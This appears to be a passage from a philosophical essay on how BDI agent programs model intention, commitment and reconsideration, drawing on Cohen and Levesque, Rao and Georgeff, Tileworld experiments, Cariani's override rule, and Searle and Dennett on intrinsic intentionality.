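Creel quotes a more extreme example against Cohen and Levesque, from the computer scientist Munindar Singh. In it, Singh has a persistent goal that the German politician Helmut Kohl be on top of Mount Everest. Singh never comes to believe that this won't happen, and if he ever believes that Kohl is there, he is right. Cohen and Levesque assume that nobody keeps such a goal forever, and Singh can give it up only if he believes that Kohl has reached the top or never will. He must therefore come to believe, correctly, that Kohl is there. It follows that Kohl will reach the top of Everest, even if neither of them tries to make it happen.

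Creel's remedy is to replace the assumption that no agent keeps a goal forever with more limited assumptions. The example also shows that a persistent goal has little to do with action, since only Cohen and Levesque's definitions of intention require the agent to do anything.

### How far the clause about belief helps

Those definitions cover the simplest passer-by case, in which the passer-by opens the door before the robot has touched the button. The robot's intention to open the door requires the robot itself to have done something after which the door is open, and in this case it has not.

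The clause about believing that one is about to act excludes other accidents. Chisholm's nephew runs over his uncle without realising who it is, so he doesn't believe beforehand that he is about to kill him. In Bridewell's example, Amelia intends to give away her old winter coat but can't find it, because her mother has already put it in the donation box. She gives up looking and takes the box to the donation centre, so she gives the coat away unintentionally. Cohen and Levesque's clause gives the right result, since she didn't believe she was about to donate it.

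The clause fails when the belief is present but the right causal connection is missing. Suppose the button has no power. The robot presses it, believing that this will open the door, just as the passer-by pulls the door open. The definition counts this as carrying out the intention, because the robot had the required belief and acted, and the door was open afterwards. The "and then" in the definition gives only the order of events. As Creel says, the logic has no causal links between actions and the facts that hold after them.

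Cohen and Levesque's definition also leaves out skill. In another example of Bridewell's, someone playing darts for the first time aims at the bullseye with every throw, hits it once and then misses badly. Bertram Malle and Joshua Knobe found in experiments that people consider skill an important part of acting intentionally, so they may call the hit lucky. If the beginner was overconfident and believed that the dart was about to hit, the definition would count the hit as carrying out an intention.

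Meyer and colleagues present a simplified definition of intention that loses some of this protection. On their version, an agent intends p if it has a persistent goal that p and believes it can achieve p by its own action. The agent needs this belief when it forms the intention, but its action no longer has to bring about p for the intention to succeed, so even a passer-by can fulfil the intention simply by making p true.

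However, requiring the agent to produce the result directly can be too strict. A robot without an arm might ask the passer-by to open the door, and if she opens it because the robot asked, the robot has carried out its intention to get the door open. Meyer and colleagues report a definition by David Sadek and Philippe Bretier that allows this, because the agent only has to do something after which the result eventually follows. But the definition would also cover a case in which the passer-by ignored the robot and a caretaker happened to open the door an hour later.

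Cohen and Levesque's definition also makes it hard for an agent to try again. If the robot presses the button and the door stays shut, it may want to press it once more. But an agent can intend to have done something only if it believes it has not yet done it, and the robot has just pressed the button in the required way. Creel illustrates the difficulty with someone who jumps for the edge of a cliff, misses and wants to jump again. Creel's solution is to include the expected result in the intention, so that the robot intends to press the button and thereby open the door, which it has not yet done. This brings the definition closer to what people mean when they say they tried and failed, but the definition still needs an account of "thereby".

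### Attempts and actions

A person can try to raise her arm and fail, as William James's patient did. Lorini, Herzig and Castelfranchi (2006), in *Introducing Attempt in a modal logic of intentional action*, make this the basis of their logic, replacing basic actions with attempts. In slightly simplified notation, their two central principles are

- Goal(attempt a) ↔ attempt a
- do a = attempt a ∧ Pre(a)

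Under the first, an agent attempts an action if and only if it has the goal of attempting it. Under the second, performing an action is attempting it when its preconditions, Pre(a), hold. The preconditions for raising an arm might be that nobody has tied it down and that it isn't paralysed. Trying to raise a paralysed arm has no effect on the outside world, but an arm with a rope round it may rise a few centimetres.

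The logic can therefore describe the robot's arm jamming on the way to the button as a failed attempt. Lorini and colleagues also separate the effects of trying from those of succeeding. Someone who points a gun at you and tries to pull the trigger may scare you even if he can't move his finger, but he will wound you only if he pulls it and the gun is loaded.

They define an intention in action, citing Searle, as the goal of successfully performing an action now. The agent attempts the action and doesn't believe that the action's preconditions fail. It need not be sure of success, so the definition fits the example of the man making ten carbon copies. An agent can also intend to attempt something without intending to do it. In the philosopher Alfred Mele's example, Brett offers Belton fifty dollars for attempting a chess problem, whether or not he solves it, so Belton may intend only to attempt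 it.

Lorini and Herzig developed this into a fuller logic in 2008. Meyer and colleagues give its central principle as "can and attempts implies does", meaning that if an agent intends to attempt a feasible action, the action will take place. This is closer to Searle's account than Cohen and Levesque's definition is, because the attempt stands between the agent's goal and the result. It also explains why the climber whose fingers slip before he tries to let go has not performed the action, since he made no attempt.

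But the logic still doesn't represent the goal as causing the attempt. The symbol ↔ means only that neither occurs without the other, which would also be true if the attempt produced the goal. The logic also doesn't describe how an agent guides a movement. Lorini and colleagues imagine a football robot with the goal of turning right, advancing and shooting. If another player blocks the robot, it still attempts all three actions in order, because no step in the sequence involves looking. A human player would notice the obstruction and adjust.

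The robot at the unpowered button shows another limit. Lorini and colleagues write laws that state when an attempt has a given effect, for instance that pressing the button opens the door if there is power. They assume that these laws are complete, so a closed door stays closed after an attempt to open it if the conditions for success do not hold. But a passer-by could open the door just as the robot presses the unpowered button, which would contradict this assumption. The logic does not wrongly credit the robot with opening the door, because it excludes this case. An engineer could add the passer-by's action to the laws, but the program would then need a way to determine which of the two actions opened the door.

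*Modeling Attempt and Action Failure in Probabilistic STIT Logic* (Broersen, 2011) uses probabilities to account for other agents. It defines an attempt to produce a result as the choice that maximises the chance of producing it, given the agent's beliefs about what others are choosing at the same time. Suppose the robot thinks the door is 90 per cent likely to open if it presses the button and 30 per cent likely if it waits. Pressing then counts as attempting to open the door, even if a passer-by gets there first. This definition works well for assigning responsibility for trying, but it doesn't determine who succeeded. It could also count standing still as an attempt to open the door, if the corridor is so busy that the robot's arm would get in people's way and waiting gives the door the best chance of being opened.

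A program could keep better records without a complete theory of causation. It could store "the door is open" and "the robot opened the door" as separate outcomes, and record the second only if the door's motor was running when the door began to move. This check would detect the case of the dead button, but not every unusual case that philosophers have described.

### When the scanner is faulty

Perception needs a causal connection in the other direction, from the world to the robot. If the scanner jams and reports an open door whatever is in front of it, the robot's belief will be true when the door happens to be open. But by Searle's condition the robot has not perceived the door, because the door did not cause the report.

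The loop cannot represent this. The program copies the scanner's report into the belief store, where it looks the same as a report from a working scanner. The logics have an operator for belief but none for perception, and they evaluate beliefs only by whether they are true, so they do not distinguish a lucky guess from a proper observation.

If the door is closed, the jammed scanner does more damage, because the program believes that it has succeeded, gives up its intention to open the door and drives the robot into it. Rao and Georgeff's main theorem shows only that the agent will come to believe that it has succeeded. To prove that it does succeed, they have to add an axiom that its beliefs are true, and they admit that real agents would often find this difficult to satisfy. They suggest limiting the axiom to beliefs about the present or about basic actions. But the robot's mistake is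 about the present, so even the weaker axiom assumes that it can't happen.

Andreas Herzig and Dominique Longin give belief an even larger role. As Meyer and colleagues explain, Herzig and Longin argue that an agent can drop a goal as achieved only when it believes it has achieved the goal, so its goal should be to believe that p, and not just that p be true. They imagine a general who sends a message and is certain that he will never find out whether it arrived. Under Cohen and Levesque's definition, he can have the goal that the message arrive, but Herzig and Longin disagree because he could never tell when to stop pursuing it.

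Their proposal makes sense for a program that needs a stopping condition, but it changes what the goal is about. If the robot's goal is to believe that the door is open, a jammed scanner that produces this belief satisfies the goal even when the door is closed. People also want things they will never know about, such as the happiness of their great-grandchildren. It seems better to keep the goal about the world and treat belief as evidence that the agent has reached it. A false belief would then leave the goal unsatisfied.

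An engineer can make the program more like perception by storing where each belief came from and whether the sensor was working. The robot could also push the door slightly and check whether the reading changes. In ordinary seeing, the experience continues to depend on the thing seen, and the push tests whether the reading depends on the door in the same way. This would reveal the jammed scanner even if the door happened to be open.

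### Little Nell

Believing that a plan will succeed can also lead a program to abandon it. The computer scientist Drew McDermott illustrated this in 1982 with a scene from melodrama. Little Nell is tied to a railway track as a train approaches, and the hero, Dudley, decides to rescue her because she is going to die. Once he has decided, he expects to succeed, so he concludes that she isn't going to die. He then no longer has a reason to rescue her, so he drops the plan.

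The robot could make the same mistake. It intends to press the button because the door will otherwise stay shut. It then predicts that the door will open, stores this as a belief and drops the intention as unnecessary. If it revises the prediction, it will form the intention again and go back and forth in front of the door.

Cohen and Levesque's definition stops the robot from giving up its goal in this way. The robot may drop a persistent goal only if it believes that the door is open or never will be, not if it believes that the door will be open later. Rao and Georgeff address the problem by modelling the future as branching. The robot believes that it can reach a future in which the door is open, and that it will get there if it carries out its intended actions. It also believes that it may not get there if it does something else, so expecting success gives it no reason to stop.

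Expecting success should still make the robot stop in some cases. If it sees a caretaker coming to open the door, it can reasonably leave the button alone. It believes that the door will soon be open, as it does in Dudley's case, but here, unlike in Dudley's case, the expected result doesn't depend on its own action. A program therefore has to store what its predictions depend on.

This is also a reason not to treat an intention simply as a belief about what one will do. Such a belief can help the robot plan its afternoon, but if it is stored with predictions about caretakers and trains, the program may use it as a reason not to act. Velleman can reply that people know which of their beliefs they are making true. A programmer would have to mark those beliefs in the data, and the easiest way is to store intentions separately.

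### Unwanted side effects

Someone who intends to have a tooth filled may be certain that it will hurt, but she doesn't intend the pain. She can still plan for it by bringing a painkiller. Similarly, an engineer may want a robot to avoid a button at night because it sounds a loud chime, without making the chime one of the robot's aims.

This is a problem for a logic in which goals are facts that hold in all the futures an agent has chosen. If the patient believes that every future with a filling includes pain, every future she chooses with a filling will include it too. The pain is then a goal in Cohen and Levesque's broad sense. It need not be a persistent goal, because she might stop believing that pain will follow and drop the goal. But Rao and Georgeff object that if she always keeps that belief, she is committed to the pain under the definition, except in trivial cases. One is when she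 is already in pain, since nobody can have a persistent goal that she believes is already met.

Rao and Georgeff avoid this by allowing extra goal trees. Every tree that the patient believes possible must contain a goal tree, but a goal tree need not be part of any tree she believes possible. The filling is painless in one of these extra trees. Pain therefore doesn't occur in every goal tree, so it isn't a goal, even if she is sure it will happen. The same approach works for intentions.

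This produces the right result, but it gives the patient goal trees that she thinks could never be real. The logic also makes every agent intend all logical truths, so the delivery robot intends that the door be open or not open. Rao and Georgeff acknowledge this familiar weakness of logics based on possible worlds. They also let agents intend any proposition, although agents act only on intentions to perform certain actions. Meyer and colleagues mention a logic by Su and others that avoids unwanted side effects but has the drawback that someone can prefer tea and cake together without both preferring tea and preferring cake.

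The program separates intended results from side effects more simply than the logics do. Its intention store contains "door open" and "press the button" but not "sound the chime". If the door opens and the chime fails, the program has nothing left to do and the robot drives on. If the chime sounds and the door stays shut, the robot looks for another way through. The difference lies in what the robot does when each fails to occur, so drawing it doesn't require an impossible world in which a filling is painless. Although the logics are meant to specify what a program should do, the program is a better guide to this distinction.

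### Adding language models and ontologies

The robot's plan library has to cover everything the robot might meet, which is a serious limitation outside a tidy corridor. Researchers have long tried to give programs more background knowledge through ontologies, which are formal descriptions of kinds of things and how they are related. An ontology could tell the robot that a fire door is a door and that lifts stop working during a fire. Boer and Sileno (2026) observe in *Anchoring Distributed Agency* that researchers seeking this general knowledge have moved from ontologies to language models, which learn it from text. Language models cover far more, but what they have learned is hard to inspect and sometimes false.

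A language model usually acts as an agent through a surrounding program, or harness, which manages its memory, runs a loop, calls tools and handles errors. A BDI program does much the same work. Yet Boer and Sileno find that current agents make surprisingly little use of earlier research on systems of interacting agents, including work on BDI programs.

An engineer could combine the two by using a language model to interpret the robot's surroundings and a BDI program to maintain the stores. Suppose a note on the door says "Wet floor. Use the lift." The language model would turn the first sentence into a belief that the floor beyond the door is wet, and the second into a new option or goal. An ontology could check the result, for example by rejecting an entry that classifies the floor as an agent. The two sentences have different directions of fit, and the combined program has to sort them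 correctly because its later behaviour depends on which store each one enters.

The BDI part would make some errors easier to trace. If the robot went to the lift for no good reason, an engineer could look for the belief or goal that sent it there. But the stored beliefs and goals would be only as reliable as their inputs. If the language model generated a false note, the program would treat it like a report from the jammed scanner and would need the same record of where the belief came from.

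Another approach is to look for intention in what an agent does, without needing an intention store. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) proposes numerical measures of agency and intention for agents that act under uncertainty, and uses them to analyse behaviour after an autonomous system has caused unintended harm. This could help investigators when a system has no readable intentions or when they don't trust its records. It is less suited to intentions that have not yet led to action. If a robot decided to press the button at noon but ran out of battery at eleven, its decision would still be in memory, but there would be no movement to analyse.

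## When a program should reopen a decision

The delivery robot ruled out the lift because the detour would have made it miss its three o'clock collection. That makes sense if the collection matters. But suppose the parcel contains urgently needed medicine, and the robot is only due to collect a box of old newspapers. It should then at least compare the two jobs, which it can't do if the program discards every option that conflicts with an existing intention.

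A program that constantly compared every option with every intention would lose the benefit of having intentions. People mostly rely on habit to decide when to reconsider, but a programmer has to write a rule for it.

### The filter and its override

*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) describes two mechanisms that run side by side in the design later known as IRMA. The compatibility filter lets through only options that fit the agent's plans. The filter override contains conditions under which an option deserves attention even though it doesn't fit. If an option meets one of these conditions, the program suspends the conflicting intention and weighs the two against each other. The override does not adopt the new option, and the agent may well keep its old intention.

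The filter is only useful if it takes much less computation than deliberation. It could check something simple, such as whether two activities overlap in time or place. Bratman and colleagues accept that such a simple filter will make mistakes. A "leaky" filter lets through some options that conflict with the agent's plans, while a "clogged" one blocks some compatible options.

The override can also make mistakes, which they illustrate with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie has decided to fix a faulty display by replacing the picture tube, and brings a new tube along. The table shows six things that could happen next.

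| What Rosie finds | What Rosie does | Does this pay? |
|---|---|---|
| The contrast is turned off | Reconsiders and turns it up | Yes, because this is much cheaper than a new tube |
| The old tube is repairable | Reconsiders and repairs it | No, because repair is only slightly better and the decision took a long time |
| The old tube is repairable but will soon fail again | Reconsiders, then replaces it as planned | No, because the plan stayed the same |
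| A spare tube that is worse than the one Rosie brought | Carries on | Yes |
| A spare tube that is slightly better and easy to compare | Carries on | No, because a quick comparison would have been worthwhile |
| A spare tube that is slightly better but hard to compare | Carries on | Yes, because the comparison would have kept Rosie from important work |

Bratman and colleagues call the agent cautious in the first three cases, where the override triggers, and bold in the others, where it doesn't. In the last case Rosie installs the inferior tube, but they don't consider this a flaw in the design, because finding the better one would have taken more effort than it was worth.

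No useful override could get all six cases right. If an override triggered only when deliberation would lead to a worthwhile change, the program could skip deliberation and adopt the new option. The designer must therefore choose which mistakes to risk. If tubes are expensive, Rosie should probably reconsider whenever there might be an alternative to using one, even though this will sometimes waste time. If one tube is much like another, Rosie should ignore spares and occasionally miss a better one. Bratman and colleagues suggest that an agent might eventually adjust its own override, making it less sensitive after too much fruitless deliberation and more sensitive after too many missed opportunities.

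### Three kinds of commitment

Rao and Georgeff approach the problem from the other side, by defining how long an agent keeps an intention. In their logic, ◇ means "eventually" and U means "until". If we write I(φ) for INTEND(inevitable ◇φ), the intention that φ will inevitably come about, their three strategies are

- blind commitment: I(φ) → inevitable [I(φ) U BEL(φ)]
- single-minded commitment: I(φ) → inevitable [I(φ) U (BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ))]
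- open-minded commitment: I(φ) → inevitable [I(φ) U (BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇φ))]

A blindly committed agent keeps its intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent may also drop its intention if it no longer believes success is possible, and an open-minded agent may also drop it if success is no longer one of its goals.

Blind commitment fails when the task is impossible. Suppose builders have bricked up the only door to the office. Rao and Georgeff's other axioms imply that an agent believes it could achieve whatever it intends, so a blindly committed robot can't recognise that there is no way in. Rao and Georgeff also assume that no agent keeps an intention forever. The robot can give up its intention only by believing that it has delivered the parcel, so it must eventually believe this, even if the parcel is still on board.

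A single-minded robot can give up on a delivery if the door is bricked up. But if the door is usable and the recipient cancels the order, delivery is still possible, so the robot has to keep trying even though the recipient no longer wants the parcel.

An open-minded robot can drop the delivery once it is no longer a goal, so its intentions are only as stable as its goals. The formula doesn't limit how often those goals change. If the program recalculates them every second, and the delivery and the collection are about equally valuable, the robot may keep turning round in the corridor and complete neither. Rao and Georgeff can prove that an open-minded agent will come to believe it has succeeded only by assuming that it keeps its goal until then, and they point out that the agent can't control whether this condition holds.

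They also describe a mixed strategy that is open-minded about ends and single-minded about means. With this strategy, Rosie could abandon the repair if nobody needed the terminal any more. But if Rosie found the contrast turned off, Rosie would still replace the tube, because replacing it is still possible. None of the three formulas mentions a better alternative. The formulas describe when an agent may drop an intention, and the override describes when it should reconsider one, so a program could use both.

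### Experiments on a grid

Researchers first compared such rules in the early 1990s in Tileworld, a simulation that Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette introduced in 1990. An agent moves around a grid, avoiding obstacles and pushing tiles into holes. Each hole is worth points, and holes appear and disappear as the agent works. Pollack and Ringuette intended this as an abstract version of a robot delivering messages around an office.

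The override Cariani describes triggers when a new hole is worth over v points more than the current one, where v is set by the experimenter. With v at 3, an agent heading for a 5-point hole will ignore a 7-point hole but consider a 9-point one. If v is low enough, the agent will consider every new hole.

For the deliberation itself, one version of the agent calculates a "likely value" for each hole:

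likely value = points ÷ (distance from agent to hole + twice the distance from the hole to each tile it needs)

Suppose the 5-point hole needs one tile and is 6 steps away, with a tile 2 steps from it. Its likely value is 5 ÷ (6 + 4) = 0.5. The 9-point hole also needs one tile but is 12 steps away, and the nearest tile is 6 steps from it, so its likely value is 9 ÷ (12 + 12), or about 0.38. The override makes the agent reconsider, and after deliberating it carries on as before. Its caution gained nothing, as in the example of Rosie and the old tube.

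David Kinny and Michael Georgeff (1991) used a simpler version of the task and replaced the override with a timetable. Their "cautious" agents reconsidered at every tick of the simulation's clock, their "bold" agents finished one plan before considering another, and a third group reconsidered after a fixed number of ticks. Cariani prefers to call the bold agents stubborn, since "bold" could equally describe agents that change their plans often. Kinny and Georgeff judged the agents by effectiveness, a measure of the score that can be compared between runs. Bold agents did better when the grid changed slowly, because they wasted no time reconsidering, while cautious agents did better when it changed very fast.

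The time planning takes also matters. Suppose a hole is ten steps away and planning takes one tick. A bold agent plans once and arrives after 11 ticks, while a cautious agent that plans before every step arrives after 20. If the hole disappears after 15 ticks, only the bold agent scores. But if planning takes a tenth of a tick, the cautious agent also arrives after 11 ticks and scores. And if the hole disappears after 3 ticks, the bold agent walks the rest of the way for nothing, while the cautious agent can turn to another hole at its next step.

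In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the comparison in a richer Tileworld, using an override instead of a timetable. Agents in the original Tileworld had only one kind of goal, so they had little to deliberate about. In the new version, the agent also had to keep itself fuelled and stockpile tiles, and it earned extra points for matching the shapes of tiles and holes. Pollack tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 runs of 80,000 ticks for each combination.

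More committed agents tended to do better, though only up to a point. The difference between the most and least committed agents was modest but statistically significant at every rate of change except the slowest and the fastest. On the slowest grid there was usually enough time to think about everything, and on the fastest both agents scored very badly. As the grid changed faster, the benefit of commitment grew, peaked and then shrank, but it never became negative. Pollack explains this by two competing effects. Faster change gives the agent more options and less time to think about them, which makes filtering more useful. It also means the agent can complete a smaller share of its tasks, so missing a good one matters more.

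Kinny and Georgeff found that cautious agents did better when the grid changed very quickly, but Pollack never found this. The override may explain the difference. Kinny and Georgeff's bold agent ignored everything until it had finished its plan, while an agent whose filter has an override can still respond to an exceptionally good opportunity. The experiments support having some commitment in a changing environment, but an engineer can't use them to decide how much to give a robot in a real office, where tasks don't come with point values.

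### Choosing whether to deliberate

In all these experiments, the researchers fixed the agent's policy in advance. Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, let the agent decide while it is running. They borrow an idea from Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who treated deliberation as one more action that an agent could choose. Before each step, the program compares deliberating with simply taking the next step of its plan. In outline,

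value of deliberating = expected improvement in the next action − cost of the time it takes

and the program deliberates only if the result is positive. For example, suppose the robot's next step is worth 10, and the program estimates a 30 per cent chance that deliberation would find a step worth 16. The expected improvement is 0.3 × 6 = 1.8. If the delay costs 1, the program should deliberate, and if it costs 2, the robot should keep moving. In Tileworld, agents that used this method outperformed agents with fixed policies.

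The method could lead to a regress. Schut and Wooldridge (2002), in *The Control of Reasoning in Resource-Bounded Agents*, distinguish thinking about which opening move to make in chess from thinking about whether that question is worth any thought. The second kind, which they call meta-reasoning, also takes time, so a player might ask whether it is worth doing, and then whether that question is worth asking. A program that had to justify every calculation with an earlier one would never make a move.

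Schut and Wooldridge avoid this by keeping the calculation simple. They consider only one kind of deliberation and assume that it leads straight to an action. They also assume that the agent knows the probabilities of changes in its environment and that these stay the same, which they admit may be a strong assumption. The program runs the resulting calculation on every pass through its loop, with no step that decides whether to run it. This stops the regress, but only because the designer has fixed a policy one level up. If the office becomes much busier and the program still uses the old probabilities, it will reconsider at the wrong times and be unable to detect the mistake.

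In a later version that Cariani discusses, Schut, Wooldridge and a colleague used two rough estimates. The first is the agent's distance from the hole it is heading for. The second is its average distance from all the squares on the grid, divided by the estimated number of new holes since it last deliberated. The agent carries on if the second number is larger. For example, an agent 6 steps from its hole, with an average distance of 8, carries on if one new hole has appeared (8/1 = 8, which is more than 6) and deliberates if two have (8/2 = 4, which is less than 6). This is sensible because the more new holes there are, the more likely it is that one is close.

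Cariani doubts that comparing these numbers counts as reasoning about reasoning in any interesting sense. The agent runs a simple test on its surroundings, and the test leaves out obvious considerations, such as how many points the holes are worth. If meta-reasoning broadly means anything that controls when an agent deliberates, the term applies to every rule in this section and doesn't help anyone choose between them. The criticism also suggests avoiding the regress by looking for a good test instead of calculating the value of deliberation.

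### Cariani's rule

Cariani wants a rule that is precise enough to program, works for more than one task and takes almost no computation to apply. He thinks each of the earlier rules lacks at least one of these features. Kinny and Georgeff's timetable depends only on the passing of time, not on what has changed. Pollack and Ringuette's override is too specific to the original version of Tileworld. For example, suppose an agent has 99 points and wants to reach 100 as soon as possible. It is heading for a 5-point hole when a 1-point hole appears close by. Filling the closer hole would get it to 100 sooner, but under a rule that compares points, the agent would keep heading for the 5-point hole.

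An override that compared how desirable the two options are overall would work for any task. But the program would have to deliberate to work out overall desirability, so the override would take about as much computation as the deliberation it is supposed to avoid.

Cariani therefore proposes comparing separate factors that contribute to desirability, which he calls determinants. In Tileworld they include a hole's points and its distance. He counts a determinant as known if the agent has a reliable estimate of it at little or no cost. His rule is that an option should reopen deliberation if, for at least one known determinant dᵢ,

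dᵢ(alternative) − dᵢ(current) > τᵢ

where τᵢ is a threshold for that determinant. An improvement on one factor is enough, and each factor can have its own threshold.

The rule compares an option only with the agent's current answer to the same question. A new hole is compared with the hole the agent intends to fill, since both answer the question of which hole to fill next, but not with an intention to refuel at noon. If the agent has no answer to a question yet, there is no decision for the override to reopen, and the agent can consider the question in the ordinary way when it becomes relevant.

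In Cariani's worked case, an agent can fill a 2-point hole 4 squares away or a 5-point hole 6 squares away. It deliberates and chooses the 5-point hole. The filter then removes the 2-point hole from consideration, and the agent concentrates on finding tiles. Next, a 7-point hole appears, worth 2 points more than the current one. The agent reconsiders if its threshold for points is below 2. Otherwise it carries on, unless the new hole is sufficiently better in some other way, such as being much closer. Even if the agent reconsiders, it may stay with the 5-point hole.

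The rule also works outside the grid. Rosie's known determinants might include the price of parts and the length of a job. If a new tube costs $200 and adjusting the contrast costs nothing, the saving is well above any reasonable threshold, so Rosie reopens the decision. Rosie does not reopen it for a spare tube with the same price and installation time.

Cariani doesn't require the agent to deliberate using these determinants. It could instead value options in a complicated way, perhaps one that nobody can easily break down into factors, and also have a rough model of what usually affects the result. The agent would use the rough model for the override and the full valuation for deliberation. He takes this idea from research on explaining machine-learning systems, in which a second, simpler program estimates which factors influenced the first. Critics complain that such explanations can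 misdescribe how the first program works. This matters less for an override, which only has to identify options worth a closer look.

However, looking at one factor at a time can give poor results. Suppose the agent is heading for a 5-point hole 10 steps away, and reconsiders only if a new hole is better by more than 2 points or more than 3 steps. If a 7-point hole appears 7 steps away, the agent ignores it, because it is better in both respects but neither improvement is large enough. If an 8-point hole then appears 40 steps away, the agent reconsiders because of the extra 3 points, even though the hole is too far away to be a good choice. An agent that tracks many factors would constantly reconsider over poor options like this, because almost every new option is much better in some respect.

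Cariani can reply that an override is bound to make mistakes, and that a designer can add further determinants, such as points per step. He does something similar for the agent with 99 points by making progress towards 100 a determinant. But each addition depends on knowing the task, which makes the rule less general than it seems, and an override that checked enough combinations of factors would again take as much work as deliberation. He also leaves the designer to set the thresholds. He says researchers still need to compare his rule with its rivals in simulations, which would have to show that a short list of determinants is good enough.

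### Settling a question or saving time

One could argue that these programs only imitate the way people settle questions, because a question kept closed just to save time was never really settled. Pollack and Ringuette remarked that a separate filter may be redundant if deliberation is extremely simple, and Cariani agrees that an agent with effectively unlimited computing power for its task doesn't need one. With a fast enough processor, the delivery robot could therefore do without the filter and choose afresh at every step, and it should deliver parcels at least as well.

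The best reply is that this confuses the reason for having a filter with what the filter does. While the filter is in place, the program uses the three o'clock collection to work out what else to do, and doesn't weigh the lift against it at all. The program therefore treats the collection as settled, whatever the designer's reason for building it this way. People also settle questions partly because they have too little time to think.

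Besides saving time, plans help organise our lives, both over time and socially, as Bratman says in *Rational Planning Agency*. A colleague who has the newspapers ready at three needs to know that the robot will come, and a faster processor in the robot doesn't help her. A robot that constantly recalculates could take her inconvenience into account before changing its mind. But constant recalculation can still cause trouble when two robots meet in a corridor and each can pass on the left or the right. Neither side is better, and each robot's best choice depends on what the other will do. If both recalculate instantly, they may keep switching sides together. At least one of them has to pick a side and stop recalculating, even if recalculating takes no time or effort.

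This reply seems right for the designs with a filter. It doesn't apply to Kinny and Georgeff's cautious agents, which make each choice afresh and so never settle on a hole, even if they choose the same one repeatedly.

People and programs may still need different standards for when to reopen a question. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman conjectures that designers of planning programs may not need the exception he makes for people who can plainly see that they would do better to change course. The designers could judge a program's habits entirely by the results. If Rosie's override saves time over a year of repairs, Rosie is working properly even when it ignores a better tube. A human technician who saw that the spare tube was better, and had time to use it, could not excuse ignoring it by saying that her habits usually work well.

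## Whether a machine's states have a direction of fit of their own

The delivery robot's goal store differs from its belief store because the code uses it differently, whatever the two stores are called. On Searle's view, though, this use doesn't give the goal store a direction of fit of its own. If the door stays shut, he would say that the engineers have an unfulfilled desire and the robot only has symbols in its memory.

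### Intrinsic and derived intentionality

Jafarov sets out Searle's comparison of three sentences about thirst. "I am thirsty" can describe a desire that a person really has. The French sentence "j'ai grand soif" really means that the speaker is very thirsty, but only because French speakers use it that way. "My lawn is thirsty" is a figure of speech. Searle calls the person's intentionality intrinsic, the French sentence's derived, and the lawn's "as if".

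His view of programs then rests on three premises:

1. Only minds have intrinsic intentionality.
2. A program's states are about something only because people use or interpret them that way, as with a sentence.
3. A state has a direction of fit only if it is about something, since otherwise there is nothing for the world to match.

It follows that any direction of fit in a program's states comes from people.

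The first premise reflects Searle's view that mental states are biological features of the brain, as real as digestion, and that they are conscious or could become so. The premise doesn't exclude every machine, since Searle holds in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) that brains are machines and that other machines could think if they had equivalent causal powers. He denies only that running a program is enough. The second premise is plausible for the delivery robot, whose engineers chose the word "door", but less obvious for a neural network whose internal states nobody labelled.

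Searle also argues that giving up the distinction would make "everything in the universe mental", because everything follows laws of nature and so behaves as if it were following a rule or pursuing a project. The philosopher Daniel Dennett replies that we should ascribe beliefs and desires only where they help us to explain or predict behaviour. Physics already explains why a lectern doesn't move, so we don't need to say that it wants to stay where it is. But a chess computer's next move is much easier to predict if we assume that the computer wants to win. Jafarov, who otherwise sides with Searle, thinks this answers the objection.

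### A vending machine in Panama

Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, rejects the first premise because he thinks people have no intrinsic intentionality either. He describes a vending machine that goes into a state, Q, when someone inserts a US quarter. Sometimes a worthless slug also puts it into Q, and we call that a mistake. The owners then ship the machine to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same weight, thickness, diameter and material as a US quarter. The machine works as before, but now a US quarter counts as a slug.

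Dennett asks whether the machine is right when it accepts its first balboa. He answers that it is right if the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it because it could detect balboas, but that if it arrived by mistake, its first acceptance means nothing. On his account, there is no deeper fact about what the machine's state Q means.

Searle can agree with all of this, since he thinks the machine's intentionality is derived. He and Dennett disagree about people. Suppose Jones, who knows horses, travels without realising it to a planet of "schmorses", which look just like horses but are a different kind of animal. When he sees one, he either falsely believes it is a horse or truly believes it is a schmorse. Searle's side thinks there must be a fact about which belief he has, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett thinks the answer depends on the same practical rules of interpretation as it does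 for the vending machine.

Dennett also compares people to a robot built to protect its owner, who wants to sleep until the year 2401. The robot's aims would derive from its owner's. Similarly, natural selection designed people as "survival machines" for their genes, so our aims derive from theirs, and genes have aims only in the "as if" sense. So if the robot's intentionality is derived, ours is too.

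Jafarov replies that this confuses two kinds of derivation. Our minds derive from our genes through the biological process of evolution, while sentences and artefacts derive their meanings from people who give them tasks. Searle's distinction concerns only the derivation of meaning, so the fact that minds evolved does not make their intentionality derived in his sense.

Jafarov's reply is a good answer to the argument from genes, but it may not help Searle with machines that learn. Jafarov says natural selection is irrelevant to artefacts, but training a network is rather like selection, because it keeps the connections that work and changes the ones that don't. Engineers choose what to reward, but they usually don't assign a task to each connection. A trained network may therefore be less like a sentence than Jafarov assumes.

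### Raising an arm

Searle holds that the difference between my raising my arm and my arm merely going up is that, when I raise it, my intention causes the movement. Hauser (1994), in *Acting, Intending, and Artificial Intelligence*, points out that we draw the same distinction for robots. If a technician lifts a robot's arm to check its alignment, or a short circuit jerks it upwards, the robot has not raised its arm, just as I have not raised mine if a doctor lifts it or a seizure jerks it. So either robots have intentions, or something other than an intention can make the difference and Searle's account of action is wrong.

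Searle could reply that a robot acts only in the weak sense in which the wind uproots a tree. Hauser answers that robots, like people, do things under some descriptions and not others. If a robot raises its arm to turn on a light and this also alerts a prowler, Hauser says that turning on the light was the robot's aim, because its designers programmed it to do that, but alerting the prowler was not. Searle could then say that the aim is really the designers'.

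In another, more helpful example, Hauser's computer starts a printer to its east by sending an electric signal east. If he moved the printer to the west, the computer would still start it, but would no longer send the signal east. So the computer acts under the description "start the printer", and this depends on which program it is running, not on how anyone chooses to describe what it does.

Water running downhill will also take another route to the bottom if someone blocks its path, so Hauser needs to explain what the program has that the water lacks. A critic, Gunderson, accepted that such machines act but denied that they have minds, because we are convinced that they are not conscious. Hauser replied that this conviction does not outweigh the evidence of what the machines do.

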